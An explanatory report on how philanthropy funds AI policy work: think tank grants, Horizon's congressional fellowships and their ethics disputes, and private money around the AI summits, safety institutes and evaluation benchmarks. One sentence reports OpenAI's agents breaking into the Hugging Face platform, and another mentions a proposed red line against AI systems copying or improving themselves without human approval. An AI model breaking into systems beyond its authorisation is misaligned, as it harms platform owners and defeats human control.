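Most of these grants were general support, or close to it. An organisation can use general support to pay rent, move researchers from export controls to model testing when legislators introduce a relevant bill, or finish a report that doesn't interest its funder. If it has project funding, it must do the work described in the grant or ask the funder to approve a change.

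The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, has given the Foundation for American Innovation both two years of general support and a grant for a single podcast, *The Realignment*, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation*. Some grants combine general and project support. In 2025 the Packard Foundation, another large American grantmaker, gave the same think tank $1.7 million over two years as core support, but only for a project on the future of the federal government, according to Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation*. At RAND, the $10 million for Canary is project money, while the 2023 gifts left almost everything to the discretion of Matheny, whom the funder already knew and trusted, rather than to RAND's researchers in general.

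In practice, a grant for a specific project can differ little from general funding. Suppose a think tank has $3 million of its own and plans to spend $1 million of it on chip policy. If a funder then gives it $1 million for chip policy, the think tank can use the grant for that work and spend its own $1 million on the director's next priority. The grant in effect pays for that priority, even if it is labeled as a chip policy grant. This is one reason it is so hard to match a grant to a report.

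General support is also temporary. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered both general support and project grants, with typical awards of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A director with an 18-month general support grant can choose what to write, but will have to ask the same people for more money within about a year.

### The dispute over independence

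Critics, including politicians and people inside think tanks, argue that think tanks which depend on one funder come to share its concerns. According to a 2023 Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, some RAND employees worried that after taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting the ideas of effective altruism into policy. Their concern deserves some weight because they knew RAND well and had little to gain from embarrassing it. But the newsletter shows only that they were worried, and it does not say how many were.

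Cruz went further in his September 2024 letter, demanding a detailed account of RAND's part in the executive order. Parts of the letter are careless. Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also named Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, although Matheny had left it in December 2023. He gave no instance of Open Philanthropy telling RAND what to conclude.

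For the two years after ChatGPT, however, the main donor behind these think tanks had a personal stake in a company that their proposals would affect. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

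Figures on how much think tanks depend on a single funder are patchy. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, shows $13.0 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and 2024, of which $9.2 million, or about 70 per cent, came from Good Ventures. The Washington Examiner reports that CSET's early funding came almost entirely from Open Philanthropy. RAND is much less dependent because it also has government contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation seems to be the least dependent of the four. Its president, Zach Graves, said in The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash* that no funder provides more than 10 per cent of its revenue, and that its work shapes funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around".

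RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied more generally that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Berger, responding for Open Philanthropy in his March 2024 review, welcomed hard questions about its influence and said he wanted more funders to enter the field. He also wrote that its grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely a catastrophe is, what form it might take and how to prevent it.

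His example was research on AI and biological weapons. One group of grantees had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. RAND, also a grantee, reported that current models did not increase the risk. In RAND's experiment, some teams planned a biological attack with a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Experts judged the plans, and those made with a model were not significantly more workable. RAND published this result even though it was inconvenient for a funder that worries about this danger.

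Berger's example is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not dictate findings, but much weaker evidence against the worry at RAND, which was about whose ideas entered policy. Both groups were studying whether AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, the question an existential-risk funder would choose. The example could not have included researchers who think such studies distract from discrimination or job losses, because they disagree about what to study. Members of the House Science Committee had a different objection to RAND's work on the subject. When they warned a government agency in December 2023 about its plans for AI research grants, they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

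Funders can narrow a debate without pressuring anyone because, as the Washington Examiner notes, donors often choose people who already agree with them. Matheny had worked on dangerous technologies for years before Open Philanthropy backed him, and he already thought they were important. The money let him hire and train far more people who shared that view, while a think tank with the opposite view had no comparable patron among the existential-risk funders.

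More funders would make think tanks more independent only if those funders wanted different things. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. This made the centre a little less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but the money came from Jaan Tallinn, who has much the same fears about AI as Open Philanthropy does.

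## How do privately funded government fellowships work, and why are they disputed?

A placement fellowship puts a specialist on an official's staff, whereas a think tank has to persuade officials from outside. The best-known such fellowship in AI policy is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that grew out of a fellowship Open Philanthropy started in 2021. Horizon's supporters say that Congress and the federal agencies badly lack people who understand AI. Its critics say that a donor with strong views on AI should not pay the people who help write laws about it. Some people accept both claims.

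### From application to placement

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea around 2019, while hiring staff for CSET. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience. It was often safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and he knew of few programmes that trained technical people in policy. Open Philanthropy let him run a trial fellowship in-house, and after one cycle he turned it into a separate organisation.

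According to Open Philanthropy's call for the 2023 cohort, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, applicants sent a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay of up to 500 words. They did not need policy experience, but those who wanted to work in Congress or an agency needed several years of professional experience and some expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology.

Successful applicants then trained part-time for ten weeks, usually while keeping their jobs. They learned how government works and how to write for policymakers, and spent a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. Those going to Congress trained full-time for three weeks with a partner organisation.

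In the next stage, matching, the organisers suggested offices, made introductions and coached candidates for interviews, but each candidate had to win a place. Candidates for agencies and think tanks had two months after training to find a host, and those for Congress had three weeks. Anyone who didn't find one in time left the programme. All 15 finalists in the first cohort found a host.

Placements lasted a year, or six months for recent graduates, and fellows could usually renew them once. Congressional fellows could expect to brief members, prepare for hearings and draft legislation. Most fellows received $105,000 a year and junior ones $70,000, plus $15,000 for health care. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Pay has since risen, and a 2026 notice from the Horizon Institute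 for Public Service lists pay from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

The host supervises the fellow but does not pay them. According to Open Philanthropy, the funder paid some fellows in the first cohort directly, as a scholarship, and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service now provides the salary and benefits itself, according to its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

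Most of the first fellows worked outside government, despite the programme's reputation. A list from Open Philanthropy shows ten of the 15 at think tanks and other nonprofits, three in federal agencies and two in the Senate. The Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment took two each.

### The law and the ethics rules

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows outside bodies to pay people who work for the government and is the basis for fellowships in both Congress and the agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Each chamber of Congress also has its own ethics rules.

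Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, explained these rules to a House committee during the Covid pandemic in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. The most important rule bars fellows from work related to the interests of their sponsoring organisation. Senate fellows and their supervisors must also file forms stating who pays the fellow, how much, and for how many hours. The House required no such forms and kept no records of its fellows.

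Compliance in the Senate was poor. POGO reviewed 2,014 forms on Senate fellows dating back to 1988 and found that about 16 per cent of the fellows' reports did not name the source of their pay. In a check of 442 later reports, the figure was 14 per cent. Many fellows had filed nothing. One programme listed 87 alumni, and POGO found no paperwork for 76 per cent of the little under half who had worked in Senate offices.

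The rule about sponsors' interests is easiest to apply when a bill would directly affect the sponsor. Stretton gave the example of a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, a government contractor, who worked for the Senate committee that oversees such laboratories. The committee's senior Democrat thanked the fellow by name for helping with an energy bill that affected the laboratories' work.

Horizon is a harder case because it takes no policy positions and has no business that an AI law could help, but its main donor, Open Philanthropy, plainly has an interest in AI policy. A Horizon fellow who drafts an AI bill may well be breaking the rule if it covers the interests of a sponsor's main donor, but is probably safe if it covers only the sponsor's own. The Senate's forms don't settle this, because fellows must state who pays their salary and can truthfully answer "Horizon". POGO had already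 found a similar gap in another programme, where a fellow named the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as the source of pay although the money came from an engineers' organisation.

Stretton and Zwetsloot also disagree about what fellowships are for. Stretton told the committee that they exist to educate the fellows, not to give Congress free labour, so he didn't find it odd to keep specialists from working in their own field when their sponsor had a stake in it. Keeping fellows off AI work would defeat Horizon's purpose, since it recruits AI specialists because offices need help with AI.

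### Horizon's money and growth

Press reports describe about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy as Horizon's seed grant. According to Open Philanthropy's records, it awarded the $2,869,940 in January 2022, before Horizon was independent, for a slightly different purpose, which was to pay for the first cohort, including grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme.

A much larger grant followed. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives these figures from Horizon's tax filings, in millions of dollars:

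| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.9 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| Spending | 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Total assets | 11.8 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Grantable lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures under 2023, but Horizon seems to have been promised the money earlier. Its 2022 revenue was $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures grant plus $100,000 that the related Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave that year. Nonprofits generally record a firm promise as revenue when they receive it. If Horizon's financial year matches the calendar year, Open Philanthropy had committed the $11.8 million by the end of December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Since an ordinary grant took the funder two to five months, it had probably begun work on this one before the release. The political excitement of 2023 can't explain Horizon's founding money, although it may well explain why so many offices wanted its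 fellows.

It is also unclear who paid for Horizon's later growth. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, together equal to about 83 per cent of its revenue that year. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor recommend grants while only the charity holding the account appears in the filings. The donors may or may not have ties to Open Philanthropy. Known supporters with other interests, such as the Packard Foundation, gave far less.

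The programme has grown steadily from its first 15 fellows. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, counted more than 50 placements, and by July 2026 Horizon reported more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon has also added other programmes for people moving into AI policy. Its *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes a part-time scheme that offers mentoring and up to $100,000 per participant. Its *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a three-day August workshop in Washington for people considering such a move, co-hosted by the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation.

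In a 2025 call, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that 100 per cent of its alumni had gone on to full-time posts in policy and public service or to graduate study. Founders Pledge also put the figure at 100 per cent, without mentioning graduate study, and a later description on Grantable put it at more than 90 per cent. These figures come from Horizon or from an adviser recommending it to donors, and they count jobs at think tanks, so they do not measure how many fellows stayed in government. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers. People who apply for such a fellowship already want policy jobs, and some would have found such jobs without it.

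### Older fellowships

Other organizations used Horizon's method before it did. The AAAS has placed scientists in government for about 50 years and had more than 270 fellows in Congress and the agencies in 2023, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). TechCongress, founded in 2015, had by then sent nearly 100 technologists to Congress. TechCongress is still about the size of Horizon's first cohort, with 15 fellows listed for 2026 in its *Where They're Serving*.

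TechCongress and Horizon differ most clearly in whom they select. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Bordelon that he saw an applicant's wish to work only on AI as a warning sign. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, the two technologies that most worried its first funder. TechCongress began with help from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but later stopped taking corporate money.

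Moore's figures on careers are less encouraging than Horizon's. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress, but just under a third manage to, which he blamed on tight staff budgets. His figures are not comparable with Horizon's because he counted only jobs in Congress, but they are the better guide to whether Congress keeps the expertise. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, complained that most technology fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up knowledge of its own. Zwetsloot largely agrees, and has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

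Money also moves between the programmes. When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that TechCongress and the AAAS paid for congressional fellows too. But Cause IQ lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS.

### Politico's investigation

Horizon became widely known in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were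 at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Some of these fellows had less to do with AI law than the list suggests. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little part in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking and research. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. A fellow in Blumenthal's office could have worked on the licensing plan, but the senator's spokesperson would not say whether they did.

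Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from harm AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy as examples. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, warned that Congress might make only one attempt at AI legislation before losing interest. If so, time spent on distant dangers would leave less for present ones. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both.

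The fellows' work was more varied than these critics implied. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it included auditing AI tools for equity, and that one fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme. Horizon chose these examples, and they don't show what most fellows in Congress did.

Raji also feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a rule can spare small firms and still make it harder for them to catch up. If a licence cost $5 million and applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, a start-up with a $10 million model would pay nothing. The licence would add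 5 per cent to the cost of a challenger's first $100 million model, but only 0.5 per cent to the cost of an established company's $1 billion model. Not all the leading companies wanted licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it.

### Conflicts of interest and screening

Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its senior programme officer for AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine replied that the grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

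His reply answers the charge of profiteering better than the wider worry about influence, because a donor can want a law for unselfish reasons and still have too much say in it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought that paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, went further and called Open Philanthropy's influence covert. That is unfair with regard to the fellows' names, because Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, and Open Philanthropy had published the first cohort.

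Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team worked for it as consultants. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

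The claim about screening does not fit the first cohort well. In answers posted on an online forum for effective altruists under the name Technology Policy Fellowship, the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity. The application form included a question about how the applicant's interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals. Politico found a similar preference in an August 2022 document, which also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

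Zwetsloot's statement may be literally true, because someone can be interested in the long-term effects of AI without believing that AI may kill everyone. But the organisers preferred people who shared the funder's priorities, at least at the start. Politico noted that the language about shared interests was gone from Horizon's page by October 2023, and no public evidence shows that Horizon selected people that way afterwards.

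### Criticism after 2023

POGO next publicly criticised a different fellowship. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that the AAAS had sent six AI fellows to Senate offices, with about 35 per cent of the money coming from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. A former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI had proposed the scheme. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Senate Banking Committee. This was a plainer conflict than Horizon's, since the companies sold the products that Congress was thinking of regulating. Horizon also helped fund the programme, through its $150,000 for the AAAS.

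Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Bordelon that relying on outside fellows was "suboptimal", especially when companies paid for them. But he thought fellowships were a valuable stopgap if Congress would not pay for permanent experts.

By late 2025, critics had shifted their focus from licensing to chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited Horizon's profiles of two fellows. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips.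 His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

The article counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the programme partisan. It quoted an unnamed source close to Horizon who said that some fellows doubted both export controls and effective altruism, and it reported that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Horizon repeated that it takes no positions and that hosts direct the work. The article's quotation from Stretton dated from 2023, so it was not a new finding by POGO.

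### Do fellows change policy?

Nobody disputes that fellows work on AI policy, but the cases so far do not show that a bill would have been different without them. Banks may have hosted a fellow because he already cared about chips and China. Heinrich's office took one in 2022, before Schumer began his work on AI legislation, perhaps because Heinrich was already interested in AI.

A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Such offices exist because demand for fellows far exceeds supply. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2021 call that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. If, hypothetically, 8 of 20 offices with a Horizon fellow introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and so did 6 of 20 offices that had offered a place but did not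 get a fellow, the fellows might account for only two of the eight bills. Even two could be too many, because fellows choose among their offers and may prefer the senators who are most interested in the subject.

Researchers could also compare Horizon's fellows with TechCongress's in similar offices, to separate the effect of having a Horizon fellow from the effect of having any technologist on staff. Draft bills and interviews with senior aides would help show who proposed a clause and whether someone else would have proposed it anyway. No public study seems to have done any of this. Horizon publishes the names of its fellows and their hosts, but a researcher would also need to know which offices made offers that fellows turned down.

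## What did private money pay for around the AI summits and the government safety institutes?

In late 2023 governments began building their own AI expertise in new institutes that test advanced models, and discussing the technology's dangers at international summits. Taxpayers paid most of the cost of both. Philanthropists paid for related work, such as unofficial talks with Chinese scientists, research on international agreements and tests that the institutes could use. Some of the grants that helped at the first summit predate its announcement, but several later ones look like responses to the summit.

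### The summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it that November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model, and ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave safety much less attention. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, whose main themes included economic development and wider access to AI.

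None of the four summits produced a binding treaty. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for an international deal. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027 on keeping AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### The institutes

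Sunak traced the British institute to a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the speed of progress surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It is harder to establish how much philanthropists' grantees did to persuade him. His government had set up an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, and at Bletchley he announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The same week, the United States announced its own institute inside the Commerce Department.

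The two have since grown far apart, as the table shows.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) |
| Public money per year | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million |
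| Leadership in late 2026 | Chair and interim director | Acting director, who also runs the parent agency |

Britain's AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI and advises ministers about them. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before their release, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside America to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has no power to regulate, so if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and the rest of the government but cannot stop the release.

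The institute changed its name at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on crime and risks to national security, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is almost twice its existing annual budget.

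The American centre has had a much harder time. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others hoped that it would bring the centre more money. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

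Japan had an institute by early 2024. The Star also lists institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore. Australia opened its centre in 2026, a year after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders.

### Talks with Chinese scientists

Diplomats call talks "track two" when the participants know their governments' thinking but do not speak for them. Participants can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, then take it home to officials. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Berger compared the first International Dialogue on AI Safety to Pugwash when he listed it among the events of 2023 to which Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed.

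That dialogue took place near Oxford shortly before the Bletchley summit. (A web page of the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, lists it under 2024, evidently by mistake.) Scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research on ways to verify that others are keeping to an agreement.

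The Safe AI Forum grew out of the Oxford meeting, which FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, developed with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. Heide and McGurk then founded the forum, which operated under FAR.AI's legal umbrella until it began to separate in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for work on AI policy. They probably date from spring 2024, because Open Philanthropy lists them next to two awards made that April. If so, they came after the Oxford dialogue and the Bletchley summit, and before the meeting in Venice.

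The Packard Foundation, whose concerns are much broader than catastrophic risk, began funding the dialogues after they had been running for over a year. It gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

Longview Philanthropy supported similar work with money from small donors. In 2025 its public fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Longview says at least one grant helped bring about discussions between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control. It also runs private funds, partly so that it can support confidential projects, and reports on them only to their donors. Unofficial diplomacy often depends on discretion, so philanthropists may well spend more on it than the public grants show.

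It is hard to know what the dialogues achieved. Their statements are not binding, and many of the scientists who signed them had already warned about AI in public. The meetings may have helped Chinese officials see AI as a shared problem, but the public statements can't show whether they did. The sums were small enough that a modest effect would justify them. Open Philanthropy's two grants together came to about a fifth of what it gave RAND in April 2023.

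### Research for agreements between governments

Other grants paid for work on what countries might agree on and how they could enforce it. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, received $1.5 million in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. It could spend the money on work related to the summit, the United Nations or anything else in its field.

A larger grant went to the University of Oxford in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years to create a programme in technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. The programme supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics whose technical work could help governments govern AI. For example, an agreement to limit the training of very large models would need a way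 to check what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets.

The University of Illinois received $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets one party prove a statement is true without revealing why. A company might use one to prove to an auditor that the model it sells is the one that passed a safety test, without handing over the model. Open Philanthropy lists the grant between two awards to GovAI from February 2025, so it probably dates from that month, when the Paris summit took place.

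Grantees also worked directly on the summits and institutes. The Future Society, which Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was already supporting in 2022, helped run a public consultation before the Paris summit. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a study of the first safety institutes and the problems they faced. Berger named the British summit among the events grantees had contributed to, but he did not say which grantees or what they had done.

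None of the grants in this section names a summit as its purpose. This makes sense for funders, because a summit lasts a couple of days and its host decides the agenda, whereas a research group can serve one host after another. Without a stated link, the dates of the grants are often the only evidence of whether a summit prompted them.

### Tests that governments adopted

Private money reached the institutes most directly through evaluations, which test what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are expensive to build because someone has to set up a realistic computer network or laboratory problem, check that it can be solved, and measure how long a skilled person takes.

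Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for such benchmarks in 2023 and spent about $25 million on them. Berger reported in March 2025 that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. He did not identify those benchmarks, say how much of the $25 million had paid for them, or show that the governments depended on them.

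Philanthropy also paid for labour. Arcadia Impact, another Open Philanthropy grantee, organised a team of software engineers who designed new evaluations for the British institute and worked on the system outsiders use to contribute tests to the institute.

Four AI companies also contributed. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, they announced the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, with help from philanthropists including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The fund supports independent research and standard tests run by outside groups, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The timing was almost certainly deliberate, since it gave the companies evidence of their concern to present at the summit.

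RAND's $10 million grant for Canary paid an outside group to do the testing. It came in September 2025, almost two years after the British and American institutes began.

### How public and private money fit together

The British government started with far more money than the philanthropists. The first £100 million for its taskforce was worth about $125 million in April 2023, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on all AI safety work that year. The taskforce would spend its money over several years, but it was still a very large new entrant in a field that a few donors had dominated.

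By 2025 philanthropy had caught up somewhat. That year Open Philanthropy committed about $36 million to four well-documented recipients of governance grants: RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GovAI and the Oxford initiative. Spread over the length of each grant, where known, this is roughly $19 million a year. The British institute's annual budget of $88 million is between four and five times as much.

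There were many other recipients, though. Coefficient Giving committed very roughly $61 million to $162 million in total to governance in 2025, and the British institute's budget falls within that range. The two are comparable only in scale, because the institute spends much of its money on technical testing and does not pay think tanks to write legislation.

A well-funded government institute can make some private grants unnecessary. The British institute builds its own tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. It gives away its testing software and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Scientists who would once have needed Open Philanthropy's support can now apply to the government, so funders looking for neglected work will probably find more of it in other areas.

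But a government safety institute also makes other grants more useful. Suppose a nonprofit develops a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Without a partner in government, the nonprofit may have to wait until the model is on sale to run it. The British institute sees models earlier and can talk directly to the companies, so the same test could lead to a fix before release.

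Private and public money sometimes go into the same fund. The British institute's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, combines support from governments, companies, philanthropists and investors. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called international coordination "necessary" in a statement that the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg quoted. Private donors to a joint fund like this add to public spending but give up some control over how the money is spent.

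The US centre, by contrast, has $10 million a year, less than a third of the $36 million that Coefficient Giving gave to one technical group, Redwood Research, in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform the following July, Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse what had happened. In car or aircraft safety, a government agency would normally lead such an investigation.

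Berger used this example in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that government institutes "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff", and that philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire the people it had trained.

Good evidence supports the first part of his argument. Except for senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion.

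The second part is plausible, and Jade Leung's career fits it. She helped build up GovAI when it was a small research group at Oxford, then led OpenAI's governance team, and now holds one of the top posts at the British institute. But one career is weak evidence, and Berger has an interest in the argument because his organisation makes the grants it would justify. Private groups also compete with the institutes for the same few specialists. A nonprofit with a $36 million grant may be able to offer better pay than a civil service department, and much more stability than an American centre that lost two directors in a year. Training more specialists would help both the private groups and the institutes, but it would not keep those specialists in government.

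### Which grants came first

Open Philanthropy grants usually took two to five months, though large ones could take longer, so the discussions probably began roughly that long before each award.

| Grant | Award | Discussions probably began | Latest relevant event by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, training and research ($5.5 million) | April 2023 | November 2022 to February 2023 | Release of ChatGPT |
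| Simon Institute ($1.5 million) | April 2024 | November 2023 to February 2024 | Bletchley summit |
| Safe AI Forum ($1.2 million) | Probably spring 2024 | Winter of 2023–24 | Bletchley summit |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative ($5.4 million) | March 2025 | October 2024 to January 2025 | Seoul summit |
| RAND, Canary ($10 million) | September 2025 | April to July 2025 | Paris summit |

Sunak announced the Bletchley summit five months before it took place. A grant prompted by the announcement would have arrived between August and November 2023, leaving little time to hire anyone or write anything. Open Philanthropy had already settled its April grant to RAND and its May grant to GovAI, so it had other reasons for supporting them, whatever they went on to contribute to the summit.

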